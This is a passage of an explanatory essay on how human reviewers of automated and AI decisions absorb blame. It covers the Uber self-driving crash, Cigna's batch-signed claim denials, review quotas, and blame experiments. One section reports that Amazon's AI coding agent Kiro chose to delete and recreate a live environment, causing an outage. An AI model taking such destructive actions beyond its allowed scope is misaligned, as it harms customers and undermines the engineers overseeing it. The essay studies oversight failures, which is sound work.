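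This account conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB after the crash, when she said her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. She also said she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Still, the prosecutors do not seem to have answered the point about the phone cases. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) quotes the prosecutors' reply, which called the defence's version an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez was free to present at trial.

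If the lawyers are right, she last looked away from the road because of Uber's rules, and the company deserves much more of the blame for that look. She would still bear some of it, because she did not need to look at a message from headquarters for five unbroken seconds while traveling at 45 mph.

Marc Green, a human factors expert, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the dispute over the phones misses the point. He asks why the operator felt comfortable looking away at all, and answers that she had learned from dozens of uneventful laps to expect nothing to happen. He calls it "nonsense" to think that anyone could watch the same road closely for 73 laps. His argument is more persuasive about wandering attention than about phone use, because the research shows that people lose alertness, not that most would spend a third of a trip looking down. Nobody knows how common such behaviour was among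 Uber's operators, because Uber so rarely checked.

### "Probable cause" and "contributing" factors

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Vasquez's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", and that Uber had neither adequately recognised that risk nor developed effective measures against it.

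The official probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The statement listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency only as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

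The NTSB's report does not define "probable cause". Green traces the term to a transport safety tradition that he associates with the aviation official Jerome Lederer. In that tradition, the probable cause is the one closest to the accident, and more remote causes are contributing factors. An operator is usually the last person who could have prevented an accident, so under this convention the operator's actions tend to be named as the probable cause, however much other people did to bring it about.

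However, closeness in time does not clearly single out Vasquez. As Green points out, Herzberg was still crossing the road when the car hit her, but the NTSB listed her conduct as a contributing factor. Uber's software also held back the brakes until a fifth of a second before impact, which was after Vasquez had looked up. The software's design appears in the NTSB's findings, but the statement of cause names only the company's procedures and oversight.

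The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. News outlets did not preserve this distinction between finding a cause and assigning blame. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez to be the "main cause" of the crash. This turned a technical term for the last event in a chain of causes into a statement about who was most responsible. Elish described how accident reports lead to public blame in this way.

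In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He criticised Vasquez for using her phone, but also accused Uber's managers of automation complacency because they had removed the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors considered the company's criminal liability first. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her letter came more than eight months before the NTSB published its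 findings on Uber's safety culture.

Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family about two weeks after the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty.

The charge required a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had invited the jurors to compare Vasquez with someone driving an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with someone monitoring an automated one. They also complained that the jurors never heard about automation complacency, Volvo's disabled braking or the removal of the second operator. The jurors also did not learn that an Uber employee had phoned the police to warn them about the company's attitude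 to safety.

The lawyers were right that the comparison matters, since someone who has been watching a machine for half an hour is in a different state of mind from someone who is steering. But they were wrong to claim that typical behaviour cannot be a gross departure from reasonable care. The legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and large numbers of people can fall well short of it. Uber itself treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal.

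Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, so no trial jury decided the question. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Until it decides, the law treats the offence as a misdemeanour for most purposes.

At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Morrison replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports both remarks. The prosecutor was not quite right, because Uber had given Vasquez a second job when it removed her colleague.

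### A culpable operator in a crumple zone

The four-part test of effective control mostly counts against Vasquez. She had the authority to intervene, because touching the brake or turning the wheel would have disengaged the software at once. She had the skill, after at least three weeks of training that included dummy pedestrians on a closed course. An operator who was looking ahead would also have had the information, because Herzberg was in plain view, and the time to intervene.

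It is less clear what she knew about the car. Her lawyers say she was unaware that Volvo's braking was off and that the software could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the driving system as a factor, and Uber said its training covered the system's limitations. The NTSB's account does not show that operators learned about the one-second pause. An operator who expects the car to brake for obvious hazards may reasonably feel less need to watch for them. But her main task was to watch the road in case the software failed, and she could do that without knowing how it might fail.

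So she had far more control than the benefits clerk, who could not have spotted the error, and the case for holding her culpable is strong. She knew the rule against phones and looked away repeatedly over half an hour, so this was more than a momentary lapse. She could have watched the road, or told Uber that she could not do the job alone.

The case for a moral crumple zone begins with the operator's attention, which the four-part test cannot settle. Uber gave her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, took away her colleague and hardly ever checked how she was coping. It then relied on her to save anyone the software failed to recognise. Which operator was in the seat mattered less than it seems. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and although any one of them could have stayed alert on a given night, the company could be almost certain that one would eventually look away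 at the wrong moment. The 18 it had already caught with phones were evidence of that.

Both readings can be true, because the death depended on both Vasquez's conduct and Uber's, and neither party's negligence lessens or excuses the other's. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road or if Uber had left Volvo's braking on; either change alone would probably have been enough. If the braking had saved Herzberg, Vasquez's five-second look would have been at most a reason to dismiss her.

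The unfairness is therefore in how the blame was shared. Vasquez deserved some of it, and three years of probation is a fairly mild sentence for an offence connected with a death. But she was the only person or organisation convicted, although people who were never in the car made many of the decisions that left Herzberg's life depending on one bored operator.

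## How approving AI advice becomes a formality

Vasquez could have looked up and seen Herzberg for herself, but a person reviewing AI advice often has no independent way to check it. The AI system supplies the recommendation and often the evidence for it, while the deployer decides how much time the reviewer gets and what happens if they refuse to approve it. Any of these can lead the reviewer to sign off without making a decision, even if nobody intended that.

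### What reaches the reviewer

Before a recommendation appears on the screen, other people have already decided what the system should look for, which cases should go to a person and which facts to display. The benefits clerk saw only payments that the system had flagged, with a name and an amount for each. Someone in that position can't learn from the job how often the system misses fraud, or how a flagged payment differs from an ordinary one.

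The American health insurer Cigna ran a review process of this kind for more than a decade. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and treatments it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list for denial, and a Cigna doctor signed the denials. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees said Cigna's doctors never saw the patients' records.

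Matching claims against a list is much simpler than what most people now call AI, but it leaves the person signing off in the same position. Cigna officials had already made the real decision when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage that Cigna had been paying for without review. They estimated that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna acknowledged in a company presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience". It added the test, and its doctors signed the resulting denials.

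One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

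### How long the reviewer has

Suppose a company expects a reviewer to get through 300 AI proposals in an eight-hour day that includes an hour of breaks. The reviewer has an average of 84 seconds for each proposal. If one in twenty looks odd enough to need ten minutes, those 15 take two and a half hours, and the other 285 get about 57 seconds each. A reviewer who spent four minutes on every proposal would finish only 105 of the 300.

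Ninety-six seconds may be enough to check whether two addresses match, but it is far too little time to read a medical history. Whoever sets the quota therefore decides how much checking is possible, whether or not they realize it. The quota also discourages reviewers from pursuing their suspicions, because every careful check leaves less time for the other cases.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds per case, according to the documents. At that rate, a reviewer would need six minutes for the day's 300 proposals. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take around 40 hours at the average speed. The doctors signed denials in batches, so they did not really spend even 1.2 seconds on each case. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. The medical directors received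 a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

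Muney had little reason to make the process sound worse than it was, so his account is strong evidence that the review was a formality. It is much less clear how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would have gone undetected, and the doctors would seldom have learned of their own. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter that cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent, but that rate was for prior authorizations, which the insurer decides before treatment, so it is a weak guide to small bills that arrive afterwards. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued in California, alleging that the company failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

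The clerk in the benefits office could believe that the short summary on the screen was a fair basis for a decision. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors must have known they were signing denials without opening the files. Their names still appeared on the letters, and van Terheyden first suspected that the doctor who signed his had not taken much care.

### What refusing costs

Some reviewers have time to object but feel they would have to justify it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI or other automated decision systems. A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation became the team's starting point. Anyone could disagree, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

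This asymmetry pushes reviewers towards approval even if nobody punishes a refusal. In the example of 300 proposals a day, a reason that takes five minutes to write uses up the time for three other proposals. A reviewer with a mild doubt will often approve anyway. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, they can say that they followed the system, whereas a reviewer who wrongly overrides it has no such excuse.

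The pressure does not always work. At a restaurant chain, someone came in regularly to check that staff were following an automated schedule, and one crew member said they would comply for a while and then go back to doing what they wanted. The pressure can also have a good reason behind it. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else", which is a fair point where many people depend on one plan.

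For the doctors in the study, by contrast, evaluating and overriding the AI was a normal part of the job. One radiologist said that people made the final call and the AI stayed in the background. This suggests that employers can make it easy to override the AI if they want to. But each arrangement in the study came from a different industry, so its effect can't be separated from that of the profession. The study also had only 16 participants, too few to show how common any of this is.

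In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bankers, who had no say in the decisions, had to tell the customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers asked her, not the system, why they had been turned down. Another recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could only say that he didn't know why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, but the system gave them little way to record such circumstances.

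Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", which is close to what nominal responsibility means. But having to explain a refusal is milder than taking the blame for it, and the bankers mostly complained that they could not help their customers. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. The study found that when employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer.

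### What a refusal can change

Reviewers also differ in how much their answers can change the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies review arrangements on this basis, using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. It treats the AI system as an oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The person is the oracle. In this model, a question is a "real query" only if the person's answer can affect which outputs are possible, and the power to stop the machine does not count.

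Their example is a program that plans a car journey. In what they call trivial monitoring, the program works out one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. The program would have given any driver the same route, so its output is a total function of its input, meaning that a fixed rule gives exactly one output for every possible input.

In an endpoint action, the program offers several routes and the driver's choice becomes the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction, in which the machine queries the oracle once, at the end, and returns the answer as its output. In an involved interaction, the driver and the program go back and forth about when to leave, where to stop and which kinds of road to use, and each answer affects what the program does next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which puts no limit on the number of queries.

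The mathematics does not account for how much a person can take in. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. In principle, the program could turn the exchange into an endpoint action by skipping the questions and listing a route for each set at the end. No driver could use such a list, though most could answer twenty questions.

The benefits clerk was a trivial monitor, and so were Cigna's doctors, who could at most have blocked a denial the software had prepared. An arrangement that gives the person a larger role can amount to the same thing if they always accept the first suggestion, as European judges found in a credit-scoring case. But a veto is enough to stop a harmful recommendation if the reviewer recognises it. The classification covers only the reviewer's authority, and the four-part test of effective control also includes information, time and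 skill. A reviewer who can only veto but knows when to do so has more control than one who answers twenty questions without understanding them.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the system is doing at that point, which splits one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. But they argue that making a result easier to explain in this way inevitably makes it harder to assign responsibility for it. If a person has answered thirty questions and the system has reacted to every answer, it is hard to tell which step led to the harm. With a single approval at the end, the person's contribution is obvious, but everything before it stays hidden.

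"Unavoidable" seems too strong, because they argue for the trade-off informally and do not derive it from their definitions. A record of thirty questions and answers might well help an investigator find the one that mattered. A single, clear approval can also mislead. The clerk's click was easy to trace, but it led to someone who could not have known better. A final approval makes it easy to name someone, so reviewers tend to be easiest to blame in the arrangements that give them the least influence.

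### A trial with a failing AI

A trained reviewer with good evidence, enough time and complete freedom to disagree may still be an unreliable safeguard. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system, and could replay a recording as often as they liked.

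The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to get steadily worse. The AI was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and it was wrong in all of the last ten. In those last cases, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was badly broken.

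Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's recommendation.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. Each case had only two possible answers, and the AI always recommended the wrong one in the last ten. The physicians' catch rate, the share of harmful recommendations that a reviewer stops, was therefore also 58 percent in those cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

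Physicians who judged first scored 52 percent at the end, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the 40 cases, even with the mismatched pictures, so they must have abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment had also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

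Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Yet the physicians as a group had just rejected more than half of its last ten recommendations. Apparently people can overrule a system repeatedly without concluding that it is broken. For a hospital, reaching that conclusion matters more than overruling individual recommendations, because it would lead someone to switch the system off.

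The difference between the two groups in the last block comes from only 24 people in each, so the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it is not a dependable remedy. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience did not affect the results. The physicians also had no patient present and no other clinical information. Real malfunctions are usually less drastic than a fall to zero, which would make them harder to notice.

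*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that AI assistance has raised detection rates in mammography screening and colonoscopy, and that evidence of harm from relying on it is still limited. In one trial it covers, even physicians trained in AI literacy followed erroneous advice. These findings are consistent with the heart-sound trial, which tested whether physicians notice when a system fails. AI advice can usually be useful even if the person checking it provides little protection when it is wrong.

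Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, which can monitor thousands of cases at once. A physician who sees a few dozen patients under time pressure is badly placed to notice that a system's error rate has changed.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Careless reviewers approve almost everything, but so do careful reviewers if the AI is usually right. A high approval rate is therefore not proof of carelessness. Suppose that 6 of the day's 300 proposals are harmful. The table compares three reviewers.

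| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful proposals stopped per day | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 98 percent | 6 | 100 percent |
| Approves everything unread | 100 percent | 0 | 0 percent |
| Refuses six proposals at random | 98 percent | 0.12 on average | 2 percent |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, but the random one stops a harmful proposal only about once every eight working days. The approval rate of the reviewer who reads nothing differs from theirs by just two percentage points.

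The same caution applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves and may ask the user's permission before each action. Most requests may be for harmless steps, such as opening a file. A sensible user who approves them all would leave the same record as someone who approves them without reading.

Approval figures can also leave out reviewers' work, since a reviewer who quietly corrects a recommendation before accepting it may be recorded as having agreed. According to AIhub, people in moral crumple zones prevent most failures through constant small corrections, but the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability.

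The catch rate is the better measure, but an organisation can calculate it only if it knows which recommendations were harmful. One way is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers stop. The organisation can also record whether reviewers open each file and for how long. At Cigna, the evidence of a sham review was that files went unopened and reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case, which would be just as strong if every denial had been correct.

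*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the AI, periodically testing them without it, and recording why they accept or reject its advice. Requiring reasons for acceptance as well would remove the asymmetry the recruiting director described, in which only disagreement needs a defence. Writing those reasons would take time, so a deployer that required them without lowering the quota might just get pasted stock phrases.

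### Approval when the AI acts

AI agents may complete several automated steps before a person sees anything. For example, one model drafts a plan, another retrieves data, and a tool carries out the transaction. According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual paper in *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" to describe how each step in such a workflow reduces people's moral responsibility for the result. A conceptual paper cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests why approving the last step may mean little if an error in the first is no longer visible.

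Management advisers tend to recommend naming a person responsible for each decision. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published recommendations based on a panel of 29 experts. They included "name a human accountable for every decision" and governing the whole system, including its developers and deployers. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than governing the whole system. A company that only names someone creates nominal responsibility but leaves effective control unchanged.

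When a system fails, much can depend on who or what is said to have made the decision, as a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. According to the report, as summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI work without intervention.

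Amazon disputed most of this. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

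The two accounts conflict over whether there was a second outage, and 13 hours is long for an outage described as "brief". Their explanations of the cause are more compatible than they sound. The broad permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the Financial Times' sources describe how it came to do so. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer working by hand would have had to decide to delete the environment. Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone approved the deletion.

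Calling the outage a user error places the fault with an engineer, but Amazon responded with an organisational change, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This implies that one person's settings had not been a sufficient safeguard. Amazon did not name the engineer, so this is at most a mild case of a moral crumple zone.

A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which customers could not check out. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had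 followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The AI only gave advice, which the engineer was free to ignore. How much control the engineer had depends on whether the tool showed which page its answer came from and how old that page was. Amazon again cited user error, but also admitted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

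The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. Such a rule would put experienced people between the AI and the live site. But if AI tools help junior engineers write more code and the number of senior engineers stays the same, each change would get less of a senior engineer's time, as with the 300 proposals.

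## Whom people blame in experiments

Amazon blamed user error for an outage that its AI coding agent had contributed to. Psychologists can test whether outsiders accept such explanations by telling many people about the same accident and changing only who did what. In most of these experiments, participants read a short invented story, called a vignette, and then rate each party, typically from 0 to 100.

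The experiments measure three things: how much observers blame the person nearest the machine, how responsible that person feels, and how much observers blame the developer. One can rise while another stays the same. Showing that a person is over-blamed also requires a comparison. Researchers have compared the blame a person receives with the blame given to a machine that made the same mistake, with the blame given to someone who had a human colleague instead of an AI one, and with what the person was able to do. Only the last comparison directly tests for a moral crumple zone, because the concept is about blame that exceeds a person's control.

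### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine et al. (2020) wrote stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while a standby driver watches and should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. A machine with a human on standby resembles Tesla's Autopilot. In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing.

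When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online gave a human on standby 87 points for a wrong swerve and a machine 84. When both drivers failed, participants blamed the machine less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages for each pairing, which combine ratings of how blameworthy each driver was and how far each caused the death.

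| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Participants blamed a machine 10 to 15 points less when its partner was a human instead of another machine. They blamed a human with a machine partner about 4 points more as main driver, and about 1 point less on standby, than a human with a human partner. So pairing a human with a machine mostly reduced the machine's blame rather than increasing the human's. This fits one half of Elish's metaphor, the protection of the technology, better than the other half, in which the human absorbs the impact.

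The second study, with 779 people, found the same reduction when it compared cars under shared control with cars that had a single driver. A fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 75.6. The machine's score was 59.5 when a human was on standby, and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was on standby.

It is still unclear why the machine's share of the blame fell. General leniency towards machines cannot explain it, because participants blamed a machine heavily when it alone had made the mistake. Doubts about the machine's competence cannot explain it either, because participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent. Awad and Levine suggest that people are unsure whether a machine can deserve blame. They also point to older research in which people preferred to explain a harm by a voluntary human act rather than a physical event. Together, these tendencies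 would produce the pattern in the table, with people blaming a machine that erred alone but shifting blame to the human when both made the same mistake.

Participants blamed the human more than the machine whether the human was the main driver or on standby, and they blamed the human slightly more as main driver. Being the last one able to act therefore mattered less than the cases in aviation and self-driving might suggest.

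The size of the gap in blame is less certain than its direction. In the first two studies, participants blamed the human for missed interventions about 17 points more than the machine. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five, the gap was under 4 points. The fourth presented the stories as realistic newspaper articles to 375 people and found a gap of almost 11 points. The fifth repeated this with the best sample of the five studies, a representative group of 2,000 Americans, and found a gap of only 2.6 points. The human still got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups, so the tendency was widespread, though small.

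*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. Blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was the machine.

### Blame and the ability to prevent harm

A human and a machine may make the same mistake but have very different chances of avoiding it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people with driving licences to test whether observers allow for this difference. In their story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then encounters a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes.

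Each participant read one of five versions. Robyn paid full attention in one and was distracted in the other four, either briefly or for longer, and either deliberately, such as by reading news on the car's screen, or through mind-wandering. Participants then rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, and the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer.

Participants understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this barely affected how they assigned blame. For each extra point of ability, the responsibility they assigned to Robyn, the driver, rose by an estimated 0.07 points, with a 99 percent confidence interval from a slight fall to a rise of 0.23. They blamed Robyn about as much for mind-wandering as for deliberate distraction. In the regression, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver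 and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer, and neither was held more responsible when Robyn was less able to act.

Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should not exceed ability, and so conclude that the public blames drivers too much. That conclusion is not justified for the driver who reads the news, because someone who chooses to look away has caused their own inability to respond. Observers can reasonably blame them for that, as with Vasquez's phone. The driver whose mind wanders is a much better test of the conclusion, because monotonous supervision itself makes minds wander. In that case, participants do seem to have blamed Robyn for something the job made likely.

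Participants' written comments suggest why they over-blamed the driver. Many said that the driver had agreed to supervise the car by buying or using it. Few mentioned the limits of human attention, and those who did blamed the driver less. The vignettes did not explain how automation affects attention, and 201 of the 250 participants rarely or never drove a partly automated car. Over-blaming may therefore come partly from ignorance of this effect, though the study did not test whether an explanation would change people's minds.

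*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments set in a hospital, with 780 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Depending on the version, a nurse has to authorise each decision, can step in when necessary, or has no control once the system is running. Participants rated the AI, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

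Giving the nurse any role in oversight greatly changed the nurse's rating, but it hardly mattered whether the nurse had to approve the decision or could merely step in. These observers thought the nurse had failed to do a job in either case, which counts against the idea that a reviewer will attract more blame than an operator.

The second experiment, with 520 of the participants, also varied the quality of the design. In the good versions, the system responded to the considerations that people would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Bad design significantly increased the blame placed on the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on the blame placed on the nurse. If that result holds up, evidence of bad design can spread blame to more people without reducing it for the person closest to the decision.

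### A human teammate or an AI one

In office work, it is often unclear who made a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people assign responsibility in such cases, with 1,801 participants across four studies. In the story participants are given, a two-member team at a bank processes loan applications. An investigation finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story does not reveal which member was at fault. One member is always human, and the other is either a colleague or an AI system. Participants divide responsibility between the two with a slider, on which 100 means that the human is fully responsible.

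| Study and harm | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination (302 people) | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified finances (602 people in all) | Another employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: excessive loans (296 people) | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination (601 people in all) | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
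| 4: discrimination | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the human got 7 to 14 points more blame with an AI teammate. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. Participants also saw the human as freer than the AI to choose what to do, and in the second study this perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Their view of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. People apparently reasoned that the AI was working within limits someone else had set, so any real discretion must have belonged to the human.

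An observer who assumes that the human had discretion will misjudge arrangements in which the human's responsibility is only nominal. The bankers who had to explain automated loan refusals had no say in them, and Cigna's doctors signed what the software had prepared.

However, the slider exaggerates the problem. It did not let participants blame the bank or the AI's developer, so those who thought software cannot be responsible had to blame the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues say an even split was the rational answer, but this holds only if an AI system can bear half of the moral responsibility. The studies were also not preregistered, and all four used loan processing. They show fairly convincingly that people treat an AI teammate differently from a human one, but they cannot show how much people would blame the employee if they could also blame the bank.

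The fourth study also compared how much observers blame someone with how much responsibility people take themselves. When an employee called Jo worked with an AI, observers gave Jo 64 points, while participants who imagined themselves in Jo's place took 56. The difference was about as large when Jo worked with a human colleague, so it seems to reflect people's ordinary habit of judging themselves more kindly.

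### What the person in the loop feels

Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone rather than imagine doing so. Each participant watched ten flight videos, and in each one the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

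In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that each participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how responsible they, the system and the developer were.

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also reported knowing less and having less causal influence on the crash. But they made better and faster decisions than the other groups over the first nine flights. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly in any condition, so the one-action group felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI system did not change significantly either,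 but the detailed results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

Removing every alternative made the drone safer, but the overseer then felt little responsibility for it. Leaving a second option restored that feeling and lost the gain in safety. A designer who wants both might be tempted to add one of the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn against. They also ask why a human should be required at all if people perform best when they have nothing to decide. The right to reject everything does not answer that question. Participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

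Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet participants who had seen several options felt more responsible than those who had seen one. Their feelings may have reflected the earlier flights, where the choice was real. But the result is also consistent with people judging their control by how many options they are shown, which would make it hard for people in a moral crumple zone to recognise that they are in one.

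The participants were novices, the drone was simulated and no one could get hurt. The AI was also far more reliable than most real systems, which made the one-action design look better. If the AI had sometimes removed the correct action, participants left with only one action would have crashed when it did. Participants were not asked about the deployer, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were or how much others would blame them.

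### When the machine takes the blame

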